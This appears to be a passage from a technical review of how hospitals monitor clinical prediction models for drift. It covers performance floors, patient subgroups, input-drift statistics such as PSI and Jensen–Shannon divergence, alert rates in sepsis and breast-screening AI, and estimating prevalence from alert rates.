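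Between the first quarter of 2017 and the first quarter of 2019, the composite score of XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, fell by 0.029. This was the largest fall among the six models, but XGBoost still had the highest score. EuroSCORE II had the smallest fall, 0.014, and the lowest score throughout. A limit of 0.02 on the fall from a model's starting score would have flagged the four best models but not the two worst.

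The P value that Dong and colleagues report for the falls (P < .0001) overstates the evidence, because they compared 1,000 bootstrap resamples from each period as though each were a new observation. A bootstrap resample is a random redraw of the same patients, so adding resamples can make almost any difference look significant. Judging by the spread of the resamples, XGBoost's fall was only about 1.4 times its sampling error, which chance could easily produce.

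EuroSCORE II's low score is also doubtful because it is based partly on a reported average calibration error of 36 percentage points. That error cannot exceed the sum of the average predicted risk and the average death rate, which is about 6 points in the study's patient data. The AUCs are a safer comparison, and on that measure EuroSCORE II (0.800) trails XGBoost (0.834) by much less.

A reviewer asked whether such small declines matter clinically. In response, Dong and colleagues extended the net benefit trends to 2030. They called the neural network's projected fall from 0.904 to 0.881 clinically significant and XGBoost's fall from 0.905 to 0.896 insignificant, but gave no criterion for either judgment. In *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”* (2024), they acknowledge that the field needs a limit for each metric before anyone makes updates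 mandatory.

### The choice of metric decides whether a trigger fires

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, applied several metrics to the same models and got different results. They trained separate models for acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist heart and diabetes centre. They then tested the models on later patients, up to 2021.

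No model's AUC changed significantly between years, but calibration shifted for two of the three conditions. At the community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the ideal line at higher predicted risks. The calibration of the specialist hospital's sepsis model shifted slightly. The kidney injury models stayed well calibrated. The summary calibration errors showed no clear upward trend, so a trigger based on them would probably have missed a shift that was visible on the plots.

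Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the relevant cut-offs, and the team concluded that the shifts had not affected the models' clinical usefulness. Yet at the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while sepsis remained at about 1.7% of cases. Even if the model had flagged every patient with sepsis, its PPV would have been at most about 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021.

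This change barely affects net benefit because the sepsis cut-off was only 2.67%. At that cut-off, one detected case counts as much as 36 avoided false alarms, so the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients lower net benefit by the equivalent of about 1.5 detected cases, out of nearly 17. Nurses answering the alerts might weigh them differently. The team chose the cut-off to balance the rates of missed cases and false alarms, rather than basing it on a judgement about harms.

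The finding of no difference has other limits. The team adjusted all years to the same incidence, so the result excludes any change in net benefit caused by changing incidence. Discharge codes do not record when sepsis or delirium began, so an alert counted as correct even if it came after the condition had started. Most of the authors worked for Dedalus, which developed the models.

In this case, monitoring alert volume would have prompted an investigation that monitoring AUC alone would not. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The team should decide which of these can trigger a change to the model before it sees the monitoring results, because afterwards it can usually find a metric to support either changing the model or leaving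 it alone.

### Floors for the *Klebsiella* model

The *Klebsiella* model uses a mass spectrum, a profile of molecules in the bacteria, to predict resistance to carbapenems, a group of antibiotics. Laboratory software compares its predictions with confirmed test results. If any of the plan's four measures falls below its minimum, the software raises an alert and the laboratory retrains the model. The laboratory also retrains it every six months.

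The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true classes. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. Recall is another name for sensitivity.

| Measure | Floor | 2026 monitoring run | Margin above floor, in sampling errors for six months of data | Result of calling every sample susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 0 |
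| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.91 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| MCC | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.6 | 0 |

The accuracy and MCC for the monitoring run follow from its recall and specificity, given that 11.8% of samples were resistant.

The floors are somewhat below the observed performance, not equal to it as the plan says, so a stable model should miss each one less than half the time. The recall floor is still too close to the observed recall. The hospital saw 75 resistant samples in about seven months. If true recall stays at 0.64, measured recall will fall below 0.55 by chance in about 9% of six-month periods and about 37% of single months, which contain only around 11 resistant samples. The plan does not specify how many results must accumulate before an alert counts, so its false alarm rate could be anywhere in that range or higher. Each false alarm would lead to an unnecessary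 retraining.

True recall may also be lower than 0.64. When the team fixed the cut-off in advance, using only training data, the research version of the model had a recall of 0.49. If the deployed version performed like that on future samples, its recall would fall below the floor in more than four out of five six-month periods. The alert would then be correct, but it would reflect an optimistic starting estimate rather than a deterioration in the model.

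Because 88% of samples are susceptible, a test that never detected resistance would pass both the accuracy floor and the specificity floor. Van Calster and colleagues call accuracy an improper measure for most clinically relevant cut-offs, meaning that a model with incorrect risk estimates can score better than one with correct estimates.

None of the four floors is based on what a doctor needs to know. A model performing exactly at the recall and specificity floors would miss 45% of resistant samples, and about 6% of the samples it called susceptible would be resistant. If a doctor would switch to a reserve antibiotic at a 5% risk of resistance, a susceptible result from this model could not justify withholding one, so the model could meet every floor for years and still not be good enough for that decision. *Time-split validation* rules out using the model as a stand-alone screening test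 and describes the maintenance rules as reasoned but not yet validated.

### Patient subgroups

A model's performance can decline for one group of patients while its overall figure stays acceptable. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such declines in 1.74 million operations at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also recalibrated a second set of models whenever calibration worsened across the whole patient population.

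The original pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients, so the gap widened. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups without closing the gap. Between men and women, the same model's calibration gap narrowed, but only because calibration got worse for men. Recalibration then helped men more than women, who made up about 9% of cases, and left a larger gap than the original model had in later years. A trigger based only on the gap could therefore have missed the worsening calibration for men and fired after recalibration improved it. Each group needs its own minimum performance level as well as a comparison with other groups.

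Such floors are hard to enforce for small groups. Even in this national dataset, the 95% interval for the initial difference in the mortality model's AUC between women and men ran from −0.22 to 0.12. Davis and colleagues could not track performance for racial groups other than Black and White patients, because the quarterly numbers were too small.

The problem is much worse within a single hospital. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of Amsterdam's patients, or about 25 visits a month with three or four positive cultures. The sampling error of the group's monthly AUC would be about 0.16. A uniform limit of a 0.10 fall would give a false alarm in about a quarter of months, and with ten such groups, at least one would give a false alarm in roughly 95% of months. Setting the limit at a fall of three sampling errors would stop most of the false alarms, but the AUC would have to drop below about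 0.31 to trigger an alarm, and even a model with random predictions would usually stay above that.

Collecting more data helps, but slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in sensitivity between two groups, starting from about 80%, a team needs around 1,000 patients with the outcome in each group. Collecting that many from the smaller Amsterdam group would take about 25 years. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a subgroup audit on synthetic patients and found that the size of a gap predicted statistical significance better after they divided it by the smallest gap the data could detect. An audit that finds no gap may therefore have had too few patients to detect one. They also found that false alarms and missed changes in a cumulative sum chart depended more on which simulated patients were included than on the disease, so a limit tuned on one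 cohort did not transfer reliably to another. Synthetic data cannot show how large these effects are in real hospitals.

A team can plan for small patient groups in advance. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes how to calculate the number of patients a study needs to reach a chosen precision, including within minority groups, while allowing for uncertainty about how well the model performs. If a group will never reach that number in a quarter, the team can pool data from several quarters or several hospitals, though the model may behave differently across hospitals.

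Another approach is to borrow information from other patients. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes fitting a second model that estimates how well the clinical model performs in each subgroup. This can make estimates for small groups more precise, but the estimates depend on the second model describing those groups correctly. If the clinical model fails in a way unique to one of them, the borrowed information could hide the failure. For a group with only a few outcomes a year, the monitoring report should therefore record that performance is unknown, and clinicians should review the individual missed cases.

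## Changes in the input features

A hospital can check for input drift on the day the model makes its predictions, even for patient groups with too few labels to measure performance. It then has to quantify any change and judge whether a change of that size makes the predictions worse. Dolin and colleagues treat these as distinct statistical problems, because detecting a change in the data does not establish that performance has fallen.

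### Measuring how far a feature has moved

The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the gap between two averages, divided by the patient-level standard deviation:

SMD = (current mean − baseline mean) / √[(current SD² + baseline SD²) / 2]

For a yes-or-no feature, the means are shares of patients. Researchers mostly use the SMD to check whether treated and untreated patients in a study are alike. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* points out that the SMD, unlike a t-test, does not depend on sample size. *Optimal Caliper Width for Propensity Score Matching of Three Treatment Groups* repeats a common convention that an SMD below 0.1 is negligible. The one-standard-deviation rule, on the patient-level reading, tolerates a change ten times as large. But the SMD compares only averages, so it can be zero even if the values have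 become far more spread out.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a feature's whole distribution in two periods. For each possible value, it takes the share of patients at or below that value in each period, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The P value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the distribution had not changed. With enough patients, even a trivial gap produces a tiny P value. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers the P value is 0.15%, although hardly anyone would rebuild a model because of a change that small.

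Banks also wait months for outcomes, because a new loan takes time to go bad. Most of them monitor their models with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts a feature's values into bins, such as ten age bands, and compares the current share in each bin, *p*ᵢ, with the baseline share, *q*ᵢ:

PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The usual limits for the PSI are 0.1 and 0.25. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023) call these limits arbitrary and trace them to an example published in 1994 by Lewis, a writer on credit scoring. In his example, a value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, writes that people use the limits without considering how often they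 cause false alarms or miss real changes.

These limits are still much stricter than one patient-level standard deviation. If a feature is bell-shaped and only its average moves, the PSI is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations. The limits of 0.1 and 0.25 then correspond to shifts of about 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. A shift of one full standard deviation gives a PSI of about 1, four times the level at which Lewis would have considered a new model.

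When there are few patients, chance alone can push the PSI over its limit. If the baseline is large, the PSI in a stable month, one without drift, averages about (number of bins − 1) / (number of patients that month). Yan and colleagues explain cut-offs using an illustrative project with 930 patients over ten months, or 93 a month. With ten equal bins, the PSI for each feature would average about 0.1 in stable months and exceed the lower limit in roughly 41% of them.

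The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two, *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with natural logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For small changes it is about an eighth of the population stability index (PSI), so PSI limits of 0.1 and 0.25 would become about 0.013 and 0.03. Some software reports the square root of the divergence or uses a different base for the logarithm, so a team cannot copy a limit from another hospital without checking the formula.

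The JSD handles empty bins better than the PSI, which becomes infinite when a bin has patients in one period and none in the other. The version of the PSI in Potgieter and colleagues avoids this by leaving out any bin that is now empty, but that can understate a total loss of data. If 40% of patients used to have a troponin result and none do now, this version gives 0.20, which is below the PSI's upper limit. The JSD is 0.16, about five times the equivalent JSD limit.

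An error in units can affect the result more than the choice of measure. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the ages of US cancer patients in 2000 and 2016 in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*. They reported a PSI of 2.96, nearly twelve times the upper limit, but they had used percentages where the formula needs proportions, which multiplied the result by 100. The correct value is about 0.03, which means the age distribution had not changed notably by the limits they adopted.

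### One missing laboratory value on every scale

Suppose the share of patients without a recent albumin result rises from 10% to 20% in a month with 250 patients, about the monthly number in the Amsterdam study. That month, 50 patients would have no recent result instead of the expected 25.

| Measure | Size of the change | Limit | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling errors | 5.3 | 3 | Yes |
| Patient-level standard deviations | 0.33 | 1 | No |
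| PSI | 0.08 | 0.1 | No |
| SMD | 0.28 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0.10 | 0.086 (for a P value of 5%) | Yes |
| JSD | 0.010 | None in common use | – |

The first three rows are calculated as follows. The sampling error of the share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 250), or 1.9 percentage points, so the 10-point rise is 5.3 times the sampling error. The patient-level standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30 points, so the rise is a third of a standard deviation. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) + (−0.1) × ln(0.8/0.9), or 0.08.

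The rise is almost certainly real because it is 5.3 sampling errors, and chance would produce one this large in only about two of every million stable months. The patient-level figure and the PSI are small because most patients' records have not changed. Both would be the same in a clinic with 25 patients a month, where the rise would be only 1.7 sampling errors and could easily be chance. Among the five million veterans whom the Veterans Health Administration scores, the same PSI of 0.08 would mean half a million more people had no result.

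The choice of limit matters as much as the choice of measure. In the albumin example, the share of patients without a result would have to reach about 21% to give a PSI of 0.1, and 40% to move by one patient-level standard deviation. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure that, for a yes-or-no feature, equals the change in patient-level standard deviations, but set the limit at 0.1. The albumin change would exceed that limit, while the bank's extra half a percent of men, at 0.01, would not. Du Pisanie and colleagues based it on simulated credit data, so it has no more clinical basis than Lewis's limit.

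A better trigger fires only when a change is both larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter. The statistic that Potgieter and colleagues propose to replace the PSI does this. The team chooses the largest shift it will tolerate in any bin, and the limit then depends on the number of patients. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5% false alarm rate, the albumin trigger would fire when more than about 18% of results were missing in a month of 250 patients, or more than about 16% in a month of 2,500. Clinicians still have to choose the tolerance, but they can discuss five percentage points of missing results more easily than a PSI of 0.1.

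### Watching hundreds of features

With one trigger per feature, some will fire by chance every month. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a month across the 559 features of the Penn mortality model, a team would have to raise the limit from 3 sampling errors to about 3.9. The higher limit only slightly reduces sensitivity to large changes. In the albumin example, the trigger would fire at 17.4% instead of 15.7%.

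Separate triggers for each feature can also miss a change in how the features relate to each other, an argument reported in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 publications. For example, if a software fault attached laboratory results to the wrong patients, every feature would keep its usual distribution, but the predictions would be unreliable.

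Two-sample tests on many features at once can detect such a fault. The maximum mean discrepancy is calculated from the similarity between pairs of patients. If nothing has changed, a patient from last year and a patient from this month should be as similar, on average, as two patients from the same period. Another method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If its AUC on held-out records is clearly above 0.5, the data have changed in some way.

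A combined test produces one result instead of hundreds, but a positive result does not show which feature has changed. It may also need a lot of data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) simulated an increase in the proportion of men among patients having chest X-rays. Their test detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases they tried. Sensitivity also varied between age groups, for reasons they could not explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only once it reached 30%.

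A team may also want to weight each feature's drift by how much the model relies on that feature. Suppose a missing albumin result multiplies a patient's predicted odds of death by 1.1. A predicted risk of 4% then rises to 4.4%, which hardly matters. If it multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead, the same risk rises to about 16%. The feature has drifted equally far in both cases, but multiplying each feature's distance by its importance would rank the second case higher.

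Importance scores often come from SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. Kore and colleagues note that a growing body of statistical work disputes that these values explain what features do. Even if the scores are sound, weighting shows how far a change in a feature is likely to move the predictions, but not whether they have become less accurate. It also gives no weight to a new treatment that the model has no feature for.

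### Whether changed inputs mean a worse model

A model can remain accurate when its inputs change. If more elderly patients arrive and the model estimates their risk as well as anyone else's, its calibration does not worsen. Its AUC may still fall, because patients who are all old and ill are harder to rank by risk than a mixed group, even with perfect risk estimates. A change in inputs does more harm when it increases the share of patients for whom the model already performs poorly.

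In one method from Andersen and colleagues, a team identifies regions of the data where the model's error rate is above average, then tracks the share of new patients who fall into them. This is more informative than distance from the training data alone, but the team needs labels to find those regions and has to assume that those regions stay the same.

Input features can drift without a model's performance getting worse. Kore and colleagues studied a model used to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays, using 239,235 X-rays from before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario. A test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the change after some delay, but the average AUC across the findings stayed about the same. A policy of retraining whenever the inputs drifted would therefore have led the hospitals to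 retrain a model whose performance had not visibly declined.

The drift may still have done some harm, because AUC doesn't measure calibration and an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them. When the team simulated a shift towards patients from particular hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for individual findings changed more.

Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that a mortality model trained before COVID-19 vaccination would overestimate risk afterwards. If vaccination status is not among the features and admitted patients otherwise look the same, every distance measure will stay near zero, and the hospital will discover the error only from outcomes.

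Measuring input drift is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance. Andersen and colleagues call the relation between such indirect signals and actual performance "highly unpredictable". This is an assessment from their introduction, not a pooled result, and few of the publications they found could have tested it. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only nine of the 39 described a method tested or implemented clinically. The veterans' risk score fits their assessment, since removing the drifting features did not prevent its performance from declining.

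The appropriate response to input drift is usually to check the model's performance. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, recommend re-evaluating the model on current data and considering steps such as retraining only if its performance has deteriorated. If labels are expensive, a drift alarm can help a hospital decide when to pay for them, as Kore and colleagues suggest for X-rays that a radiologist would have to label by hand. But a hospital that collected labels only after a drift alarm would miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, so it also needs some labels on a fixed schedule.

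### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of drift-triggered updating in hospital records. The team used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model, a neural network for sequential data, used 91 features, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its deployment on data from 2019 and 2020.

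Their detector needed no labels for new patients. It passed each record through a neural network trained on the baseline data, then used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare the network's outputs for baseline and new patients. The team chose this combination because it performed best on artificial shifts, made by adding noise or swapping features. Since the detector compares outputs rather than the 91 features, it will miss input drift that leaves the outputs unchanged. It in effect weights the features by importance, but it cannot show which one has changed.

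| Comparison | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Men and women | No |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, larger at younger ages |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals | Yes |
| Community hospital model applied to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Academic hospital model applied to community hospitals | No |
| Switch to a high-sensitivity troponin test at two hospitals | No |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes |
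| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19 period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, in 14-day windows | Yes |

The COVID-19 results depended heavily on the time window. The detector found no change over the whole period, but with a 14-day window it detected the first wave and Ontario's initial lockdown.

Some of the shifts came with lower performance. AUC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease after the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, and by 0.26 among those with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. The team compared many diagnostic groups, so chance may have exaggerated the largest falls. The article does not report performance after the troponin switch, so it is unclear whether the detector's finding of no shift was correct.

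Subasri and colleagues then used the detector to trigger model updates. They ran it daily on 14-day windows from March 2019 to August 2020 and compared the updated model with one that was never updated. The best settings included a P value threshold of 0.01, samples of 1,000 hospital stays and updates using the previous 60 days of data. Updating in response to drift worked better than updating at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than not updating.

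The size of the improvement is unclear. The article reports a gain of 0.44 in AUC over the locked model, but this is probably a misprint. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model would have had an AUC of 0.56 at most, barely better than guessing, yet the article reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 across diagnostic groups.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The team seems to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months of data that it used to measure the benefit, which tends to overstate it. Daily tests with a P value threshold of 0.01 would give false alarms on five or six days over 18 months without any drift, probably in clusters because the windows overlap. Detecting drift needed no new labels, but retraining did, so a hospital whose labels arrive after six months could not have used the same procedure. The results show that drift-triggered updating can work, but Subasri and colleagues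 warn that each model and dataset needs its own thresholds.

### Broken data feeds and real changes in patients

Monitoring individual features helps staff at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) find faults. Yan and colleagues describe nightly comparisons that use the JSD to measure how far each feature's values over the previous month differ from the development data. The program also records each feature's standard deviation and its percentages of missing and out-of-range values, and staff see the results on a dashboard. Yan and colleagues give no numerical limit for any of these signals. They would base decisions to adjust a model on clinical impact, such as a sensitivity or PPV below a level the clinical team has chosen.

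The extra measures help identify the cause of a change. If a feed stops, the missing percentage rises. If a laboratory switches units, many values may fall outside the plausible range. If a device freezes and sends the same reading for every patient, the standard deviation drops towards zero, even if the average barely moves. In this case, the team detects the fault from the standard deviation itself, rather than using it as the unit for a limit.

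A one-month window delays detection of a sudden failure, because most of its data predate the failure. Suppose the albumin feed fails completely in a hospital with 250 patients a month, 10% of whom normally have no result. The missing share over the previous month then rises by three percentage points a day. The increase exceeds three sampling errors after two days and reaches a PSI of 0.1 after four, but takes about ten days to reach one patient-level standard deviation. A separate check on the latest day would catch the failure at once. If the feed were working, the probability that all eight of that day's patients had no result would be about one in 100 million.

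The team should count missing values before the model fills them in. The Toronto mortality model, for example, replaces a missing result with the patient's previous one. If a feed failed, the model would keep reusing earlier results, and the filled-in feature could look normal for days while its values went out of date.

Distance measures cannot show whether the patients have changed or only how the hospital records them. Du Pisanie and colleagues illustrate this with a credit model that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone in the country for marketing, each person gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A new laboratory test that gives higher readings for the same blood sample would have a similar effect.

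To find out which has happened, staff can compare the model's inputs with the patients' charts. In the albumin example, they would look up the 50 patients without a result. If the charts contain results that never reached the model, the feed is broken and the hospital should repair it, as Mayo did when it linked its new troponin code to the old feature. Faults also tend to start on a particular day, often the day of a software update, and to affect one feature or one site. Changes in the patient population are usually more gradual and affect several related features.

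If the charts contain no results either, doctors have probably stopped ordering the test for some patients, as may have happened with BNP and D-dimer in Toronto. In that case, the data feed doesn't need repair. But if doctors used to skip the test only in patients who looked well, the model will have learned to associate a missing result with low risk. Once they skip it for other reasons, the model may underestimate the risk of seriously ill patients, so the team should check the outcomes of patients without a result separately.

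## Changes in the distribution of predictions

A hospital can also monitor the model's predictions, which does not require labels either. Each prediction combines all of a patient's features according to their importance in the model, so the team does not have to weight each feature's drift separately.

Predictions are also easy to collect. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software at Stanford that stores each prediction, with its features and the time, as soon as a model makes it. A second program adds the label once the outcome is known.

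### Mean risk, shape and alert rate

The mean predicted risk can rise or fall. The distribution can also change shape while the mean stays the same, for instance if a hospital starts to treat more very ill patients and more who are nearly well. Either change can alter the alert rate, which is the share of patients whose predicted risk is above the cut-off. Stanford's plan for the arterial disease model sets its limit on the mean, but staff are more likely to notice a change in the alert rate because each alert creates work.

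If patients' scores are normally distributed and 10% of patients are above the cut-off, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations in every score reduces that distance to 1.08 and puts 14% of patients above the cut-off. A rise of one standard deviation puts 39% above it.

| Change in the scores | An alert rate of 10% becomes | An alert rate of 2% becomes |
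|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.2 SD | 14% | 3.2% |
| Mean rises by 0.5 SD | 22% | 6.0% |
| Mean rises by 1 SD | 39% | 14.6% |
| Mean stays the same, spread grows by a fifth | 14% | 4.3% |

An alarm set to trigger when the mean score shifts by one standard deviation would miss a 40% rise in workload and would not trigger until alerts had nearly quadrupled. It would never trigger on the change in the last row, although the distance measures used for features would detect it. The same shift in scores causes a larger percentage increase in alerts when alerts are rarer. The Penn mortality model flagged 2% of patients at one of its cut-offs, and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would increase the number flagged at that cut-off by about 60%.

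Predicted risks tend to bunch near zero, so a team should use its own stored predictions instead of a normal distribution and count how many would cross the cut-off after a given shift.

The mean score is still worth charting because it is less noisy than the alert rate. With 250 patients a month and limits set at three standard errors, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would push the mean score over its limit in about 56% of months, but would push the alert rate over its limit in only about 20%.

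### Recall rates in breast screening

An AI system's recall rate, the screening equivalent of an alert rate, revealed the scanner update that Rotalinti and colleagues class as input drift. Researchers ran the commercial system on archived mammograms from 55,916 women whom NHS Grampian in Scotland had screened between 2016 and 2019. At the maker's preset cut-off, the system would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The system ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the cut-off did not suit the local machines.

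The maker then chose a new cut-off using local mammograms, and a second problem appeared. Four of the five machines had received software updates on different dates, and the AI's recall rate jumped on each machine after its update, although the AI itself had not changed. The AI's monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% with the new. The first human reader's monthly rates changed little, ranging from 3.8% to 6.9% before the updates and from 2.5% to 7.9% after them. A sudden rise in cancer is an implausible explanation, because the updates were staggered and the first reader's rates stayed steady.

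The remedy was a separate cut-off for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. Among the women held out for testing, these cut-offs lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, and the AI still flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 298 at the preset cut-off. The first human reader had flagged 261 while recalling only 5.4% of women. A chart of the recall rate could have revealed the problem without labels, but choosing the new cut-offs required confirmed cancers. So few had accumulated since the updates that the maker needed 35 extra cases.

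A much larger report from the United States found no such jumps. *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022) followed AI software for twelve months as it sorted 303,222 mammograms from 66 clinical settings into suspicious and not suspicious. The software's maker ran the analysis. At each of three cut-offs, the share of suspicious readings differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between any two months. The month-to-month standard deviations were 0.41, 0.21 and 0.19 points.

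If one mammogram in ten were suspicious, the patient-level standard deviation would be 30 points, more than 70 times the largest of these monthly figures. Staff who used 30 points as the limit would miss a jump like the Scottish one, but if they used 0.41 points, they would have to investigate a change of about four mammograms in a thousand.

Because the report pools all the sites, its steady totals are weak evidence that each site was stable. If the share of suspicious results had risen from 10% to 30% at one of 66 equally busy sites, the pooled share would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Onieva and colleagues conclude that no significant model drift occurred, but they had no cancer outcomes, so they could show only that the overall output was steady.

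Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, did a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites without letting it influence care. After about two weeks they had no cancer outcomes to check, so they used the recall rate instead. Their target was for the AI's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's. They also wanted the predicted share of cases going to arbitration to stay below 2.5 times the human-only rate.

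| Screening service | AI recall, first cut-off | Human recall, same period | AI recall, new cut-off | Human recall, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Both services exceeded the recall limit at first. After the team changed the cut-offs, one was exactly at the limit and the other was still above it. The AUC was 0.98, as in the earlier data, so a trigger based on AUC would not have detected the problem even if labels had been available. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data are a weak basis for choosing a cut-off.

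Comparing the AI's recall rate with that of a person who reads the same mammograms helps separate a change in the patients from a fault in the model. More cancer should raise both rates, while a problem with how the AI handles new images should raise only the AI's. The comparison can still mislead if the readers change. Kelly and colleagues found that their readers had become more specific since 2016, the year of the data used to set the first cut-offs. Most hospital risk models have no human reader to compare against.

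### Sicker patients and silent failures

A correct model should produce more alerts when patients become sicker. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts from Epic's sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The number of inpatients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of inpatients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%.

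Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group on the wards. The loss of healthier patients can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must reflect sicker patients or a model that scored COVID-19 patients too high. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot separate these two causes.

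On a normal curve, a rise from 9% to 21% is a shift of about half a patient-level standard deviation, which would not have crossed a one-standard-deviation limit on the scores. The University of Michigan nonetheless paused the alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. A hospital can base an alert-rate limit on the number of alerts its staff can answer, because too many alerts are a problem even when they are correct. Crossing such a limit is a reason to pause the alerts or find more staff, but it does not show that the model needs retraining.

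Predictions can also remain stable while a model fails. For example, the average predicted risk for US veterans was the same in 2016 and 2020 although the outcome had become rarer, so comparing the average predictions from those years would not have revealed the problem.

Tests on predictions miss many changes in the inputs. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, simulated shifts by resampling public collections of medical images. A test on the model's outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while most tests on image features detected at least 80%. The output test was much better than the feature tests at detecting changes in how common the disease was. A shift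 that doesn't change the distribution of outputs may be harmless, but a stable distribution does not prove that the predictions are still accurate.

### Estimating how common the outcome has become

If the alert rate has risen because the outcome has become more common, a team can estimate the new prevalence before any labels arrive. The alert rate is made up of correct and false alerts:

alert rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

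The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (alert rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to outcomes with more than two classes. In its example, a pneumonia model is built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and flags 5% of patients the following January. If the model detects 60% of pneumonia cases and flags 0.04% of other patients, the formula gives a January prevalence of 8.3%. This estimate is higher than the alert rate because the model misses many cases.

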